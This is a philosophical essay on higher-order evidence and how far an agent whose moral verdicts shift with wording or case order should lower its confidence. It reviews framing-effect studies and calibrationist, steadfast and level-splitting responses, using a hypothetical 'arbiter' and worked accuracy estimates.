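# Higher-order evidence of one's own unreliability and moral confidence

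## What higher-order evidence is, and the case of an agent swayed by wording

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well placed someone is to judge a question, rather than about the question itself. A doctor who learns that she has been awake for 36 hours has learned nothing about her patient, yet most people would want her to recheck the diagnosis. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting traces the label to arguments in the 2000s about what to do when an equally capable person looks at the same evidence and disagrees. Sceptics from antiquity to Descartes had already drawn on the fact that people reason badly without noticing. A similar worry applies to moral judgment, because people's verdicts sometimes seem to shift with morally irrelevant things, such as the order in which they read the cases.

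An agent, the arbiter, has given 100 yes-or-no moral verdicts, each after reading one description of the case. It then learns that agents of its kind would reverse about one in five of their verdicts if someone described the same case in different words, or in a different order, without changing any relevant fact. Such a reversal is a framing effect, and a verdict that the agent would have reversed if the frame alone had been different is a frame-determined verdict. The one-in-five figure is hypothetical. For people, the survey *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds that experiments give some reason, but not strong reason, to think that moral judgments track irrelevant factors.

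When the arbiter reviews its 100 verdicts, it cannot tell which ones were determined by the framing. Those verdicts came with reasons that looked as good as the rest, and it was just as sure of them, so it cannot throw out twenty or so and keep the others. Verdict 17, for example, is that a nurse acted wrongly in lying to a patient. The arbiter considered what the nurse did and why, and it reached a firm verdict, but it does not know whether it would have reached the same one under any other fair wording. How sure should it now be that the nurse acted wrongly?

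### The pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of question using a case called Hypoxia. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying alone in a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the dials and maps, knows that the readings support one answer or the other to degree 0.99, and correctly works out that she has enough. Then she looks at her altitude and realises that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that damages reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

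The gauges and maps are Aisha's first-order evidence because they bear directly on the question about fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence. For the arbiter, the first-order evidence consists of the facts of the nurse's case and the moral reasons they give, and the higher-order evidence is the news about framing. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) connects the two kinds of evidence with two ways of being fallible. A careful forecaster can be wrong because she has too little data, which a new weather report helps to fix. She can also be wrong because she misreads good data, and something like a record showing that her forecasts tend to be too sunny would alert her to that.

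Much of the debate is about degrees of confidence, or credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives a numerical variant of the pilot case. The pilot begins with a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel, reads the dials, reasons correctly and becomes highly confident. Ground control then tells her that she has had hypoxia for several minutes and that pilots in that state do no better than chance. Those who think the warning matters say her credence should fall back to about 0.5.

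Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, treats this as common sense, and he holds that the pilot would be unreasonable to trust her calculation even if it were flawless. Other philosophers disagree because Aisha's blood oxygen doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, and her readings support the same answer as before.

Elga also has a test for when an irrelevant influence should worry someone, and it bears closely on the arbiter. A scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and comes to accept a philosophical doctrine that he would have rejected at Harvard on the same evidence. Elga argues that the scholar should lose confidence if both universities teach the same standards of reasoning and students break those standards by going too easy on the arguments of local experts. If the universities instead teach different standards and their students apply them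 perfectly, the coin toss gives him no special reason for doubt, only a vivid reminder of the general sceptical worry that anyone's standards might be wrong.

The arbiter is in the first situation. It already holds that wording is irrelevant to whether the nurse did wrong. If its verdict flips with the wording, then its reasoning under at least one of the two wordings violates its own standards. If those standards favor neither verdict, firm confidence in either one violates them. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) distinguishes evidence that one's opinions are unreliable from evidence that they are irrational. Opinions can be unreliable but rational, as when someone trusts a textbook full of fabrications. The arbiter's evidence is primarily about reliability, but it also raises a suspicion of irrationality.

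### How this differs from a red light on a wall

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Defeat can be full, leaving the belief unjustified, or partial, so that less confidence is justified than before. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, describes the two familiar kinds. Bob believes that all swans are white because he has seen many white ones, and then he learns of a black one. This is rebutting defeat, because the new information supports the opposite conclusion. Coco believes that a wall is red because it looks red, and then she learns that a red light is shining on it. This is undercutting defeat, because the light makes the wall's appearance an unreliable guide to its colour without being evidence that the wall is some other colour.

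Aisha's warning resembles the second case, because hypoxia is no evidence that the tank is low. But Coco can still think her earlier reasoning was sound. A red appearance generally supports the belief that a wall is red, and she responded to it properly before she heard about the light. Aisha, by contrast, has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion, and whether she weighed them properly, if she takes the warning seriously.

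DiPaolo's example of a pilot named Andy shows the difference. Andy's plane can fly 20,000 miles on a full tank, and the tank is three-quarters full, so he has fuel for 15,000 miles. Hawaii was 16,000 miles from his starting point and he has flown 5,000, so he has enough fuel for the remaining 11,000. He still has enough fuel if we add the fact that he is short of oxygen. But adding a red light to Coco's facts lowers the probability that the wall is red.

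Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, draws the same distinction with the example of a detective. If he learns that someone planted the fingerprints, he should stop thinking that the suspect's guilt best explains them. If he learns that a drug has made his judgments about murder cases no more reliable than chance, it would be odd for him to conclude that guilt explains the prints badly after all. He has instead lost any right to trust his own sense of what explains what. The arbiter could get either kind of news. Learning that the patient had asked never to hear bad news would change the moral reasons in the nurse's case, but the news about framing does not change them.

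The arbiter has to doubt the step from the description it read to its verdict, but not the description itself, which we can suppose was accurate. This is a reason to resist comparing wording to coloured light, which changes how a thing looks, though some philosophers do treat higher-order defeat as a special form of undercutting.

The second peculiarity, the one in DiPaolo's title, is that higher-order defeat is independent of the belief's object. An air traffic controller who knows that Andy has hypoxia can tell him to be less confident about the fuel without asking which answer he reached. A friend of Coco's who knows about the red light has to ask what Coco believes, because if she already thought that the wall was not red, she has nothing to revise. The arbiter's news is like Andy's, since it would give the arbiter just as much reason to doubt verdict 17 if the verdict had been that the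 nurse did nothing wrong. This depends on the arbiter knowing how often verdicts flip but nothing about the direction. If it learned that the word "lied" pushes agents like it towards condemnation, the news would count against a verdict of "wrong" but not against a verdict of "not wrong", which is much closer to the red light case. DiPaolo claims independence only for the standard cases, so this is not a counterexample to his claim.

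Higher-order evidence is also relative to the agent it describes. Christensen imagines that he has solved a logic puzzle and then hears that his coffee contained a drug that ruins people's logical reasoning. A friend who knows everything he knows, including the fact about the coffee, has no reason to doubt her own solution. Likewise, an agent whose verdicts hold steady across wordings could read about the nurse, learn about the arbiter's weakness and stay as confident as before, unless it was relying on the arbiter's word. Ordinary evidence is rarely relative in this way. If a red light is shining on a wall, everyone looking at the wall has reason to doubt the color they see.

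In Christensen's case, 80% of people are susceptible to the drug and almost always get the puzzles wrong, while 20% are immune. The drugged puzzle-solver might reason that his answer is correct, that susceptible people almost never get correct answers, and that he must therefore be immune. If he really is immune, every step is true. The argument is also not circular in the usual sense, because none of its premises assumes that he is immune. Still, it looks absurd, especially because he has watched videos of drugged subjects defending nonsense with complete confidence. Christensen concludes that the puzzle-solver must to some extent bracket his original reasons, which means setting them aside even though he can see that they are good.

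The principle behind this, called Independence, is that one must set aside the reasoning under suspicion when judging one's own reliability on a question. Some philosophers reject it because they think it can't be rational to ignore evidence. But without some such restriction, the arbiter could argue that the nurse plainly acted wrongly, that it reached this conclusion in verdict 17, and that verdict 17 is therefore one of the sound ones. It could then clear the other 99 verdicts in the same way.

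### Where the arbiter and the pilot part ways

De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, complain that the debate has relied largely on a handful of toy examples. The arbiter is also a toy example, though its predicament has precedents. Carter and Pritchard (2017), in *Cognitive Bias, Scepticism and Understanding*, discuss a sceptical challenge that Mark Alfano and Jennifer Saul based on psychological findings that people's judgments are unreliable in a wide range of cases. Such challenges differ from the pilot's in ways that matter for what follows.

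The arbiter has learned a rate for its kind. The nearest familiar case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, is a witness who saw a murder at close range, picks a man out of a line-up, and then reads that eyewitnesses in general are overconfident. Aisha's 50% is also a group rate, but she belongs to that group because of where she is flying, so she can descend, breathe and redo the sum. The arbiter always belongs to its group. It was working normally when it gave its verdicts, and it has no better state to wait for.

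The arbiter's fault is also intermittent, since most of its verdicts would survive rewording. Hypoxia, by contrast, makes everything Aisha worked out at that altitude equally suspect, and her answers are no more reliable than a coin toss. Christensen's drug is a closer match, because it leaves a minority of people unaffected and nobody can tell from the inside whether they are in that minority. But the drug affects some people and not others, while the arbiter's fault affects only some of a single agent's verdicts. A frame-determined verdict may also be right, because the arbiter may have happened to read the wording that led it to the right answer. One in five is the rate at which verdicts would change under rewording, and deriving a credence for verdict 17 from it takes some arithmetic and some assumptions.

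The cases also differ in subject matter. Aisha will reach Hawaii or she won't, and a logic puzzle has an answer key, but no instrument reading will ever show whether the nurse acted wrongly. Researchers can still detect the instability. If agents condemn the nurse under one wording and excuse the nurse under another, one of those verdicts is mistaken. But a verdict that stays the same under every wording can also be mistaken, and comparing wordings will never reveal that. So nobody can compile for the arbiter the kind of record that tells Aisha how often pilots at her altitude get the right answer.

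Philosophers have proposed four main responses to higher-order evidence. According to calibrationism, the arbiter should match its confidence in verdict 17 to its expected reliability, which is the probability that its verdict on a matter of this sort is right, judged before it relies on its reasoning about the nurse. On the steadfast view, the arbiter may keep its confidence despite the news, as long as it judged the nurse's case correctly. According to level-splitting, the arbiter should use the moral reasons to answer the question about the nurse, and the news about framing to judge how well those reasons support its verdict. It should do this even if it ends up in epistemic akrasia, which is holding a belief while also believing that one's evidence probably does not support it. On two-standard views, the arbiter is answerable both to what its first-order evidence supports and to what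 it has learned about its own fallibility, and in a case like this one it may be unable to satisfy both.

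## How far framing changes moral verdicts in experiments

The arbiter's one-in-five rate is invented, but psychologists have tried to find the real rate for people. In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used their results against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else they believe. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, lays out his argument in five steps:

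1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing effects influence people's moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know that this is so.
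5. In those circumstances, then, moral intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.

Inferential confirmation is support from something else the person believes. If the argument works, the arbiter can't base its verdict about the nurse on the lie having struck it as wrong. It needs a supporting argument, perhaps from a principle about deceiving patients that it has separate grounds for accepting.

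Demaree-Cotton grants the first step and objects to the second. A belief is unreliable if it is likely enough to be false, and a framing effect can be real without making error likely. Eyesight also has a margin of error, but few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. She therefore amends the second step to say that intuitions are unreliable if they are likely enough to be determined by framing. The third step must then say that they are that likely to be determined by framing in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong wrote that the size of the effects made the probability of error too high, giving 0.45 as an example, but he never calculated the probability.

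Framing effects would show that people are right at most half the time only if the wording always settled the verdict, and she also suspects that this condition is easy to overlook. One wording may lead to "wrong" and another to "not wrong", and only one of these can be correct. But if the wording settles the verdict for one person in five, the other four would have given the same answer either way.

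### From a gap between groups to a flip rate

Demaree-Cotton uses a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron to estimate how likely framing is to change a moral verdict. In the experiment, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it, and he knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000. When Kathy asks which year had the defect, he says 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated how immoral this was when Nick and Kathy were strangers, acquaintances and friends. Half read the versions in that order and half in reverse. Among those who began with the strangers, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friends. The reading order has no bearing on whether it is worse to cheat a friend, so Demaree-Cotton treats the 22-point difference as the probability that a randomly chosen participant would have given the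 opposite answer in the other order.

That figure is an average. Reading about the strangers first pushes people towards "worse", and Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that it pushes nobody the other way. Of every 100 people who read about the strangers first, 88 answered "worse". On that assumption, 22 of those 88, or a quarter, would have switched if they had read about the friends first. The 12 who saw no difference would not have switched. Of every 100 people who read about the friends first, 34 saw no difference, and 22 of those, or nearly two-thirds, would have switched in the other order. She uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they are under or which way it pushes, and the arbiter doesn't know either.

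She then applied the method to the other studies of framing and moral judgment that she knew of. She left out those that did not report usable percentages and those that asked people what they would choose or prefer, rather than what is right. Thirty statistically significant effects remained. The share of people whose verdict would have stayed the same ranged from 60% to 96%, with a mean of 79.8%. Including cases where researchers looked for an effect and found none would have raised the mean. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think 80% is enough for a belief to start out justified, though she admits her intuitions about the cut-off are weak.

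The arbiter's rate is close to her average, but it measures only instability. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against treating 80% stability as 80% reliability, because people can be consistently wrong.

Demaree-Cotton's survey includes a 2012 study in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of cases for people with different amounts of philosophical training. The table shows the gap in responses between the two orders, in percentage points, for two comparisons between acts and omissions and for three general principles. An asterisk marks a gap that was not statistically significant.

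| Judgment | Non-academics | Academics outside philosophy | Philosophers | Ethics PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking someone's oxygen is morally on a par with not giving it | 16 | 16 | 12 | 9* |
| Taking someone's vest is morally on a par with not giving it | 11 | 19 | 13 | 21 |
| Chance outcomes should affect punishment | 0* | 0* | 16 | 0* |
| Killing is worse than letting die | 8 | 6* | 4* | 0* |
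| Killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect | 7 | 4* | 16 | 19* |

The pattern is messy, but it gives little sign that training helps. The ethics PhDs had the largest gap in the table, 21 points. Their 19-point gap in the last row was not significant, although a 16-point gap was significant for philosophers, presumably because there were fewer ethics PhDs. So a non-significant result is not always evidence of steady judgment.

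The result in the last row is also a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong's remedy. Among philosophers, 62% accepted the principle about killing as a means after reading the cases in one order, and 46% after the other. Someone who tries to confirm an intuition by inferring it from a principle may be relying on a principle that the order of the cases led them to accept.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later tested whether reflection, familiarity or expertise protects philosophers from framing and order effects. The effects were no smaller among participants who had to pause and reflect before answering, or among those who already knew the puzzles, held a settled opinion about them or claimed expertise on those issues. If the arbiter is like these philosophers, thinking again about the nurse will not be enough to remove the influence of the wording.

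### What the gap leaves out

Comparing group totals shows only the net effect of a frame, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found an example in 2013, using a case in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the person with the gun was "Jim", 53% of non-philosophers said that shooting was obligatory, but when it was "you", only 19% did. Philosophers shifted in the opposite direction, from 9% for "Jim" to 36% for "you". If we pooled equal numbers of the two groups, the gap between the two wordings would be less than four points.

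The same thing could happen within a single group. In the Mazda study, only 12% of those who began with the strangers saw no difference between cheating a friend and cheating a stranger. If all of them would have switched to "worse" in the other order, then 34% must have switched in the opposite direction to leave a gap of 22 points, and the frame determined 46% of the verdicts. The published percentages are compatible with any rate of frame-determined verdicts from 22% to 46%.

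A finding of no effect is even less informative. One study in Demaree-Cotton's survey used the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. In one order 46% of participants found this acceptable, and in the other 48%. These percentages are consistent with the order changing almost nobody's verdict, or as many as 94% of verdicts. Leaving sampling error aside, Demaree-Cotton's average of 80% unchanged is therefore an upper limit for the effects she counted. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticise her method on similar grounds, objecting that it hides differences between people and between kinds of intuition, and that a gap between groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's verdict depends on the frame.

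Estimating that probability requires a within-subjects design, in which the same person judges a case under both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, used this design to test four types of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They describe all earlier work on moral framing as between-subjects, but McDonald and colleagues counted 19 articles with within-subjects designs on one type of framing alone.

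One problem with within-subjects studies is that people change their answers even when nothing relevant has changed. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. The same people judged the dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate was 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient to give organs to five others, and 20% for the one about someone who could divert poison gas from five workers to one.

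If people in a within-subjects study reversed 20% of their verdicts when they read reworded cases a week later, most of those reversals might have happened without the new wording. A fair estimate of the framing effect requires a comparison group that reads the same wording twice.

Some people in the 2022 study might have changed their minds for good reasons, but the results suggest that most did not. A change made for good reasons should tend to last, but in a third round a week later, people who had already reversed a verdict were more likely than the others to reverse one. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them.

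The 2022 study also bears on a worry that Demaree-Cotton raised about her own figure. A flip rate of 20% could mean that everyone's verdicts flip a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people always flip with the frame. In the study, 46% of participants reversed none of their six verdicts between the first two rounds, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two, and about 5% reversed more. Most of the reversals therefore came from many people changing one or two verdicts each, which is how the arbiter's fault works. But these reversals were not responses to a controlled change of frame, so they do not settle how susceptibility to framing is distributed.

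### Lives saved and lives lost

The largest body of evidence concerns valence framing, in which the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other would have a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% of participants favored the certain option. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, 22% favored it.

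McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles on valence framing and moral judgment, covering 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. In between-subjects studies, the two groups' answers differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50). The within-subjects figure was 0.67, but researchers calculate it differently, so it doesn't show that the effect is larger when the same people see both frames.

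The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak results were scarce, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues applied a standard correction that added 93 hypothetical missing results to balance the set, the average effect fell to 0.22.

Both effect sizes can be roughly converted into flip rates. If opinions follow a bell curve and people are evenly split on a question, a shift of 0.50 standard deviations moves about 20% of them to the other side, and a shift of 0.22 moves about 9%. The 20% figure matches Demaree-Cotton's average, which is not corrected for unpublished studies. McDonald and colleagues say their evidence shows that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. They are right that her method can miss flips, but the pooled effects don't clearly support their conclusion.

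The meta-analysis also covers a narrow range of cases for its size. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 come from the original disease problem and another 91 from modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton left the original out of her survey because its question is which programme people would favor. Still, the effect does not seem to depend on life-and-death stakes. It was 0.43 in the 25 results that involved no risk to human life and 0.51 in the rest, and the difference was not significant.

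According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on framing still looks solid, whereas many results failed to replicate in research on priming, where psychologists tried to influence judgments with barely noticeable cues. Bad smells and other features of a person's surroundings also influence moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed, according to a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin that McDonald and colleagues cite.

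### Changes that may matter morally

A reversed verdict counts against someone's reliability only if the two versions of the case are morally equivalent. Some of the larger shifts in Demaree-Cotton's survey, including those in the captives case, came from replacing a named character with "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is irrelevant. People know more about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards than about Jim's, so their verdicts may differ because they are judging different facts.

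Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suspects that even many of the standard experiments involve rational responses of this kind. In the disease problem, for example, a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, so that the two wordings describe different prospects. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to make this objection case by case, and that changing one's verdict between truly equivalent wordings would still show unreliability. That seems right, but it means that the published figures don't directly show how often irrelevant changes in framing alter verdicts. Deciding which changes are irrelevant also takes moral judgment.

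The order of the cases is usually a safer example of framing, because changing it doesn't change the facts of any case. Judging cases separately or side by side is harder to classify. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in all, that compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when judging the acts separately, but the indirect killing as worse when judging them side by side. The acts were the same, but seeing them together makes it easier to appreciate how many more people one of them saves. The arbiter judged each case from a single description, so it never had such a comparison.

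### Whether the effects are too small to matter

In his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May argues that the evidence on framing does not undermine moral beliefs, since framing leaves most moral judgments unchanged and shifts the rest only a little. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, criticise his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were correct. According to the 2021 meta-analysis, which has several of the same authors, one reason it might be is that people can tolerate less unreliability when mistakes do more harm, and moral mistakes can break up families and friendships. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same point by saying that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard.

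The available rates suggest that most verdicts stay the same when the framing changes, and Demaree-Cotton gives reasons to expect everyday verdicts to be even more stable. Many of the experiments use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau is confident that no change of wording would shake his belief that torturing a child is wrong, and no experiment in the survey gives him reason to doubt this.

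But people may also encounter several frames at once in everyday life, and Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how they combine. If five frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, about two-thirds of verdicts would be determined by at least one of them. Real frames are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

Andow objects to counting only reversed verdicts. He concedes for the sake of argument that people's yes-or-no verdicts are stable enough, but argues that framing is still a problem because it changes how strongly people hold them. In his example, John and Jane both think that it is wrong to claim benefits one isn't entitled to and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they are likely to reach different views about a just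 welfare system. If a frame changed the strength of these convictions, it could change what someone concludes about welfare without reversing either verdict.

His evidence for such changes is less clear than his argument. He cites a study by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel in which the order of the cases shifted the average rating of four dilemmas by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations. But an average also shifts when some people change sides. In one of the four dilemmas, about opening a trapdoor, Demaree-Cotton's table shows that 52% of people opposed the act in one order and 80% in the other, even though both averages were on the same side of the midpoint.

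The 2022 study of repeated judgments better separates changes in verdict from changes in strength. Almost half of all ratings changed from the first week to the second, and about a quarter changed only in strength, staying on the same side of the midpoint. This shows that the strength of people's moral verdicts can vary a good deal while the verdicts stay the same, though it doesn't measure the effect of framing, because the wording didn't change.

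People tend to be more confident about the kinds of case on which their verdicts are stable. This doesn't show that framing moves their strongest convictions less. Andow points out that the same pattern would appear even if framing moved every verdict by the same amount, because weak verdicts need less of a push to flip. The arbiter can't use its confidence even as a clue to which verdicts are stable, since it was just as sure of its frame-determined verdicts as of the others. A flip rate would also miss some of the instability Andow has in mind. If the arbiter condemned the nurse under every fair wording, but with a credence of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under another, verdict 17 would still count as unaffected.

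## How much doubt a general error rate puts on a single verdict

The arbiter knows how often its verdicts would reverse, but it needs to know how often they are wrong. Suppose that, where the wording settles a verdict, it is as likely to lead the arbiter to the right answer as to the wrong one. Then a frame-determined verdict has an even chance of being right. Let d be the share of verdicts that are frame-determined, and let r be the probability that a verdict is right if it would have stayed the same under either wording. The arbiter's expected accuracy is

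(1 − d)r + d/2.

With d at 0.2 and r at 0.95, 80 of the 100 verdicts are stable, and 76 of those are right. The other 20 are frame-determined, and 10 of those are right, for a total of 86 right verdicts. Even if every stable verdict were right, the total would only be 90.

The table gives the expected accuracy for three values of d. The lowest is the rough flip rate for valence framing after the correction for missing studies, and the highest is the maximum consistent with the Mazda results.

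| Share of verdicts that are frame-determined | r = 1 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 46% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

At the arbiter's rate, a fall in r from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers accuracy by 12 points, while eliminating framing effects would raise it by only 9. But framing experiments measure d and not r, so they set an upper limit on the arbiter's accuracy but no useful lower limit. This matters because, as McDonald and colleagues explain, intuitionists usually call a process reliable if it is likely to produce a high proportion of judgments that are true, or at least correct in some broad sense.

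It also complicates the argument between Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton. Demaree-Cotton compares her 80% with the 55% reliability implied by his example of a 0.45 error rate, but her figure is the share of verdicts that are stable, not the share that are correct. In one way this understates her case, because a flip rate of 20% adds only 10 points of error by itself. Framing alone would produce an error rate of 0.45 only if it determined 90% of verdicts. But with d at 0.2, the arbiter would reach the same error rate if only 56% of its stable verdicts were right, and her survey doesn't rule that out.

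The even split is also an assumption. If people usually describe cases fairly, and the wording leads the arbiter to the right answer in seven out of ten frame-determined verdicts, its accuracy rises from 0.86 to 0.90. If they usually use loaded terms, and the wording leads it to the right answer in only three out of ten, its accuracy falls to 0.82. One half is a reasonable figure for an agent that has no idea whether the wordings it receives tend to favor the right answer.

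### What knowing the frame would change

In the Mazda study, the chance that a verdict was frame-determined depended on both the frame and the answer. The difference is larger in a hypothetical experiment from Demaree-Cotton, in which 90% of people call an act right under frame A and 20% do so under frame B. If nobody flips against the frame, then under frame A 78% (70/90) of the "right" verdicts are frame-determined and none of the "wrong" verdicts are.

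Suppose that stable verdicts are correct 95% of the time and that frame A is as likely to push people towards the truth as away from it. Someone who says "right" under frame A then has a 60% chance of being correct, and someone who says "wrong" has a 95% chance. A person who doesn't know which frame they saw can use only the average, about 64%.

The same thing can happen at the arbiter's lower rate. Suppose that 60% of agents like it condemn the nurse when the description contains the word "lied", and 40% do when it says that the nurse "told the patient something untrue". The arbiter read "lied" and condemned the nurse. A third of such condemnations are frame-determined, so the expected accuracy of verdict 17 drops to 0.80. If the arbiter had excused the nurse after reading "lied", its expected accuracy would be 0.95. Without this information, it has to use 0.86 in either case, which spreads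 the same total doubt evenly over verdicts that deserve different amounts of it.

An answer that goes against the frame is reassuring only if the frame never shifts anyone's answer in the opposite direction from usual. Group totals can't rule out such shifts, as the Mazda example illustrated.

### Scattered and concentrated error

It also matters which of Demaree-Cotton's two readings of a 20% flip rate is true. If error is scattered, each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being frame-determined, so the chance that none of an agent's 100 verdicts is frame-determined is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. If error is concentrated, a fifth of agents are always swayed by framing and the rest never are, so that chance is 80%.

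Demaree-Cotton suspects that people's errors are somewhere between evenly spread and fully concentrated, and she says that concentrated error might feel much more worrying. She might be happy to accept being off track a fifth of the time, but a one-in-five chance of being off track all the time is harder to accept. For verdict 17 alone, though, the expected accuracy is 0.86 in both cases.

Scattered and concentrated error have different implications when the arbiter tests its verdicts. Suppose it rereads case 40 in new words and reverses its verdict. If error is scattered, it has learned only about verdict 40, not about the nurse's case. If error is concentrated, it has learned that all 100 of its verdicts are no better than coin tosses, whereas if verdict 40 had held, it could have returned to 0.95 confidence in all of them. This leaves aside reversals that have nothing to do with framing.

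The two possibilities also differ when the arbiter combines verdicts, for example by basing a principle on five of them. The chance that all five are free of framing is only about one in three if error is scattered, but four in five if it is concentrated. So concentrated error, although it sounds worse, is better for anyone who builds moral theories out of judgments about cases.

The arbiter's errors are scattered, so it can be almost certain that it has made some mistakes. It is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. The author has good grounds for each claim in her book and believes them all. She also has good grounds for believing that the book contains errors, because every long book does, and she says so in the preface. Each belief looks justified, yet they can't all be true.

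The contradiction disappears if we use credences. The arbiter can have a credence of 0.86 in each of its 100 verdicts and, if its errors are independent, a credence of about 3 in 10 million that all 100 are right. So the near-certainty that some verdicts are wrong is no reason by itself to give up any particular one.

But the arbiter can't add a modest preface and leave its credences unchanged. To be coherent, its credences in the 100 verdicts must average to the share it expects to be right. If it is 0.99 sure of each, it is committed to expecting 99 right answers, so it can't also expect 14 wrong ones. Calibrationists and defenders of the steadfast view dispute whether it should accept the figure of 86 for itself. If it does, it still has to decide how to distribute the 14 expected mistakes among its verdicts.

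### Which class a verdict belongs to

Sinnott-Armstrong would assume that errors are spread equally across moral intuitions unless there is a reason to think otherwise. William Tolhurst and Russ Shafer-Landau both replied to his argument from framing. According to Demaree-Cotton, Tolhurst holds that an intuition is justified when it strikes someone as true and they have no reason to believe it false. Shafer-Landau offered his belief about torturing a child as a counterexample. Their replies raise the questions of whether a general error rate is a reason to doubt a single intuition and whether some intuitions are exempt.

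Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) answered them both in *How to Apply Generalities*. The core of his answer, quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, is that people who know about framing should assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. They should then apply that probability to each particular intuition until they have some special reason to put that intuition in a class with a smaller probability of error.

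He later defended this rule with an example that Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, examines at length. Suppose that 60% of the wine sold in California is made there, and you buy a glass in California. If you know nothing else, you should assign a probability of 0.6 to your wine being Californian. If you learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, you should assign a much lower probability. But until you learn this, 0.6 is reasonable, even if the wine did come from that shop. If the wine tastes Californian to you, that should make no difference unless you are an experienced taster.

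Likewise, verdict 17 may belong to a very stable class, but this can't help the arbiter until it has evidence that it does. The arbiter's feeling of certainty doesn't indicate stability, so it is like the novice's impression of the wine.

Sinnott-Armstrong replies that people do have special information in the case of the tortured child. They know that the belief is uncontroversial and stable across emotions and contexts, and that partiality is unlikely to explain it. So he and Shafer-Landau agree that the risk of error is low, but they disagree about whether the belief needs this information to be justified, which is what matters for moral intuitionism. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (Ballantyne and Thurow 2013) presents the challenge as a dilemma. If we have no reason to think that some of our moral beliefs are reliably formed, our moral beliefs are unjustified. If we do have a reason,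 Sinnott-Armstrong will say that our justification depends on inference.

Demaree-Cotton thinks that this last step confuses two beliefs. Evidence that framing effects are weak supports the belief "my intuition that turning the trolley is wrong is justified", but not the belief "turning the trolley is wrong", and she doubts that anyone could infer the second belief from that evidence. The evidence only removes an obstacle, so the intuition can still get its justification from wherever it got it before anybody raised the matter of framing. She seems right about where the justification comes from, but the inference is easier than she suggests. If 95% of verdicts in some class are right, and the verdict that the nurse acted wrongly is in that class, the arbiter can infer that the nurse probably acted wrongly, though it doesn't follow that the verdict depends on that inference.

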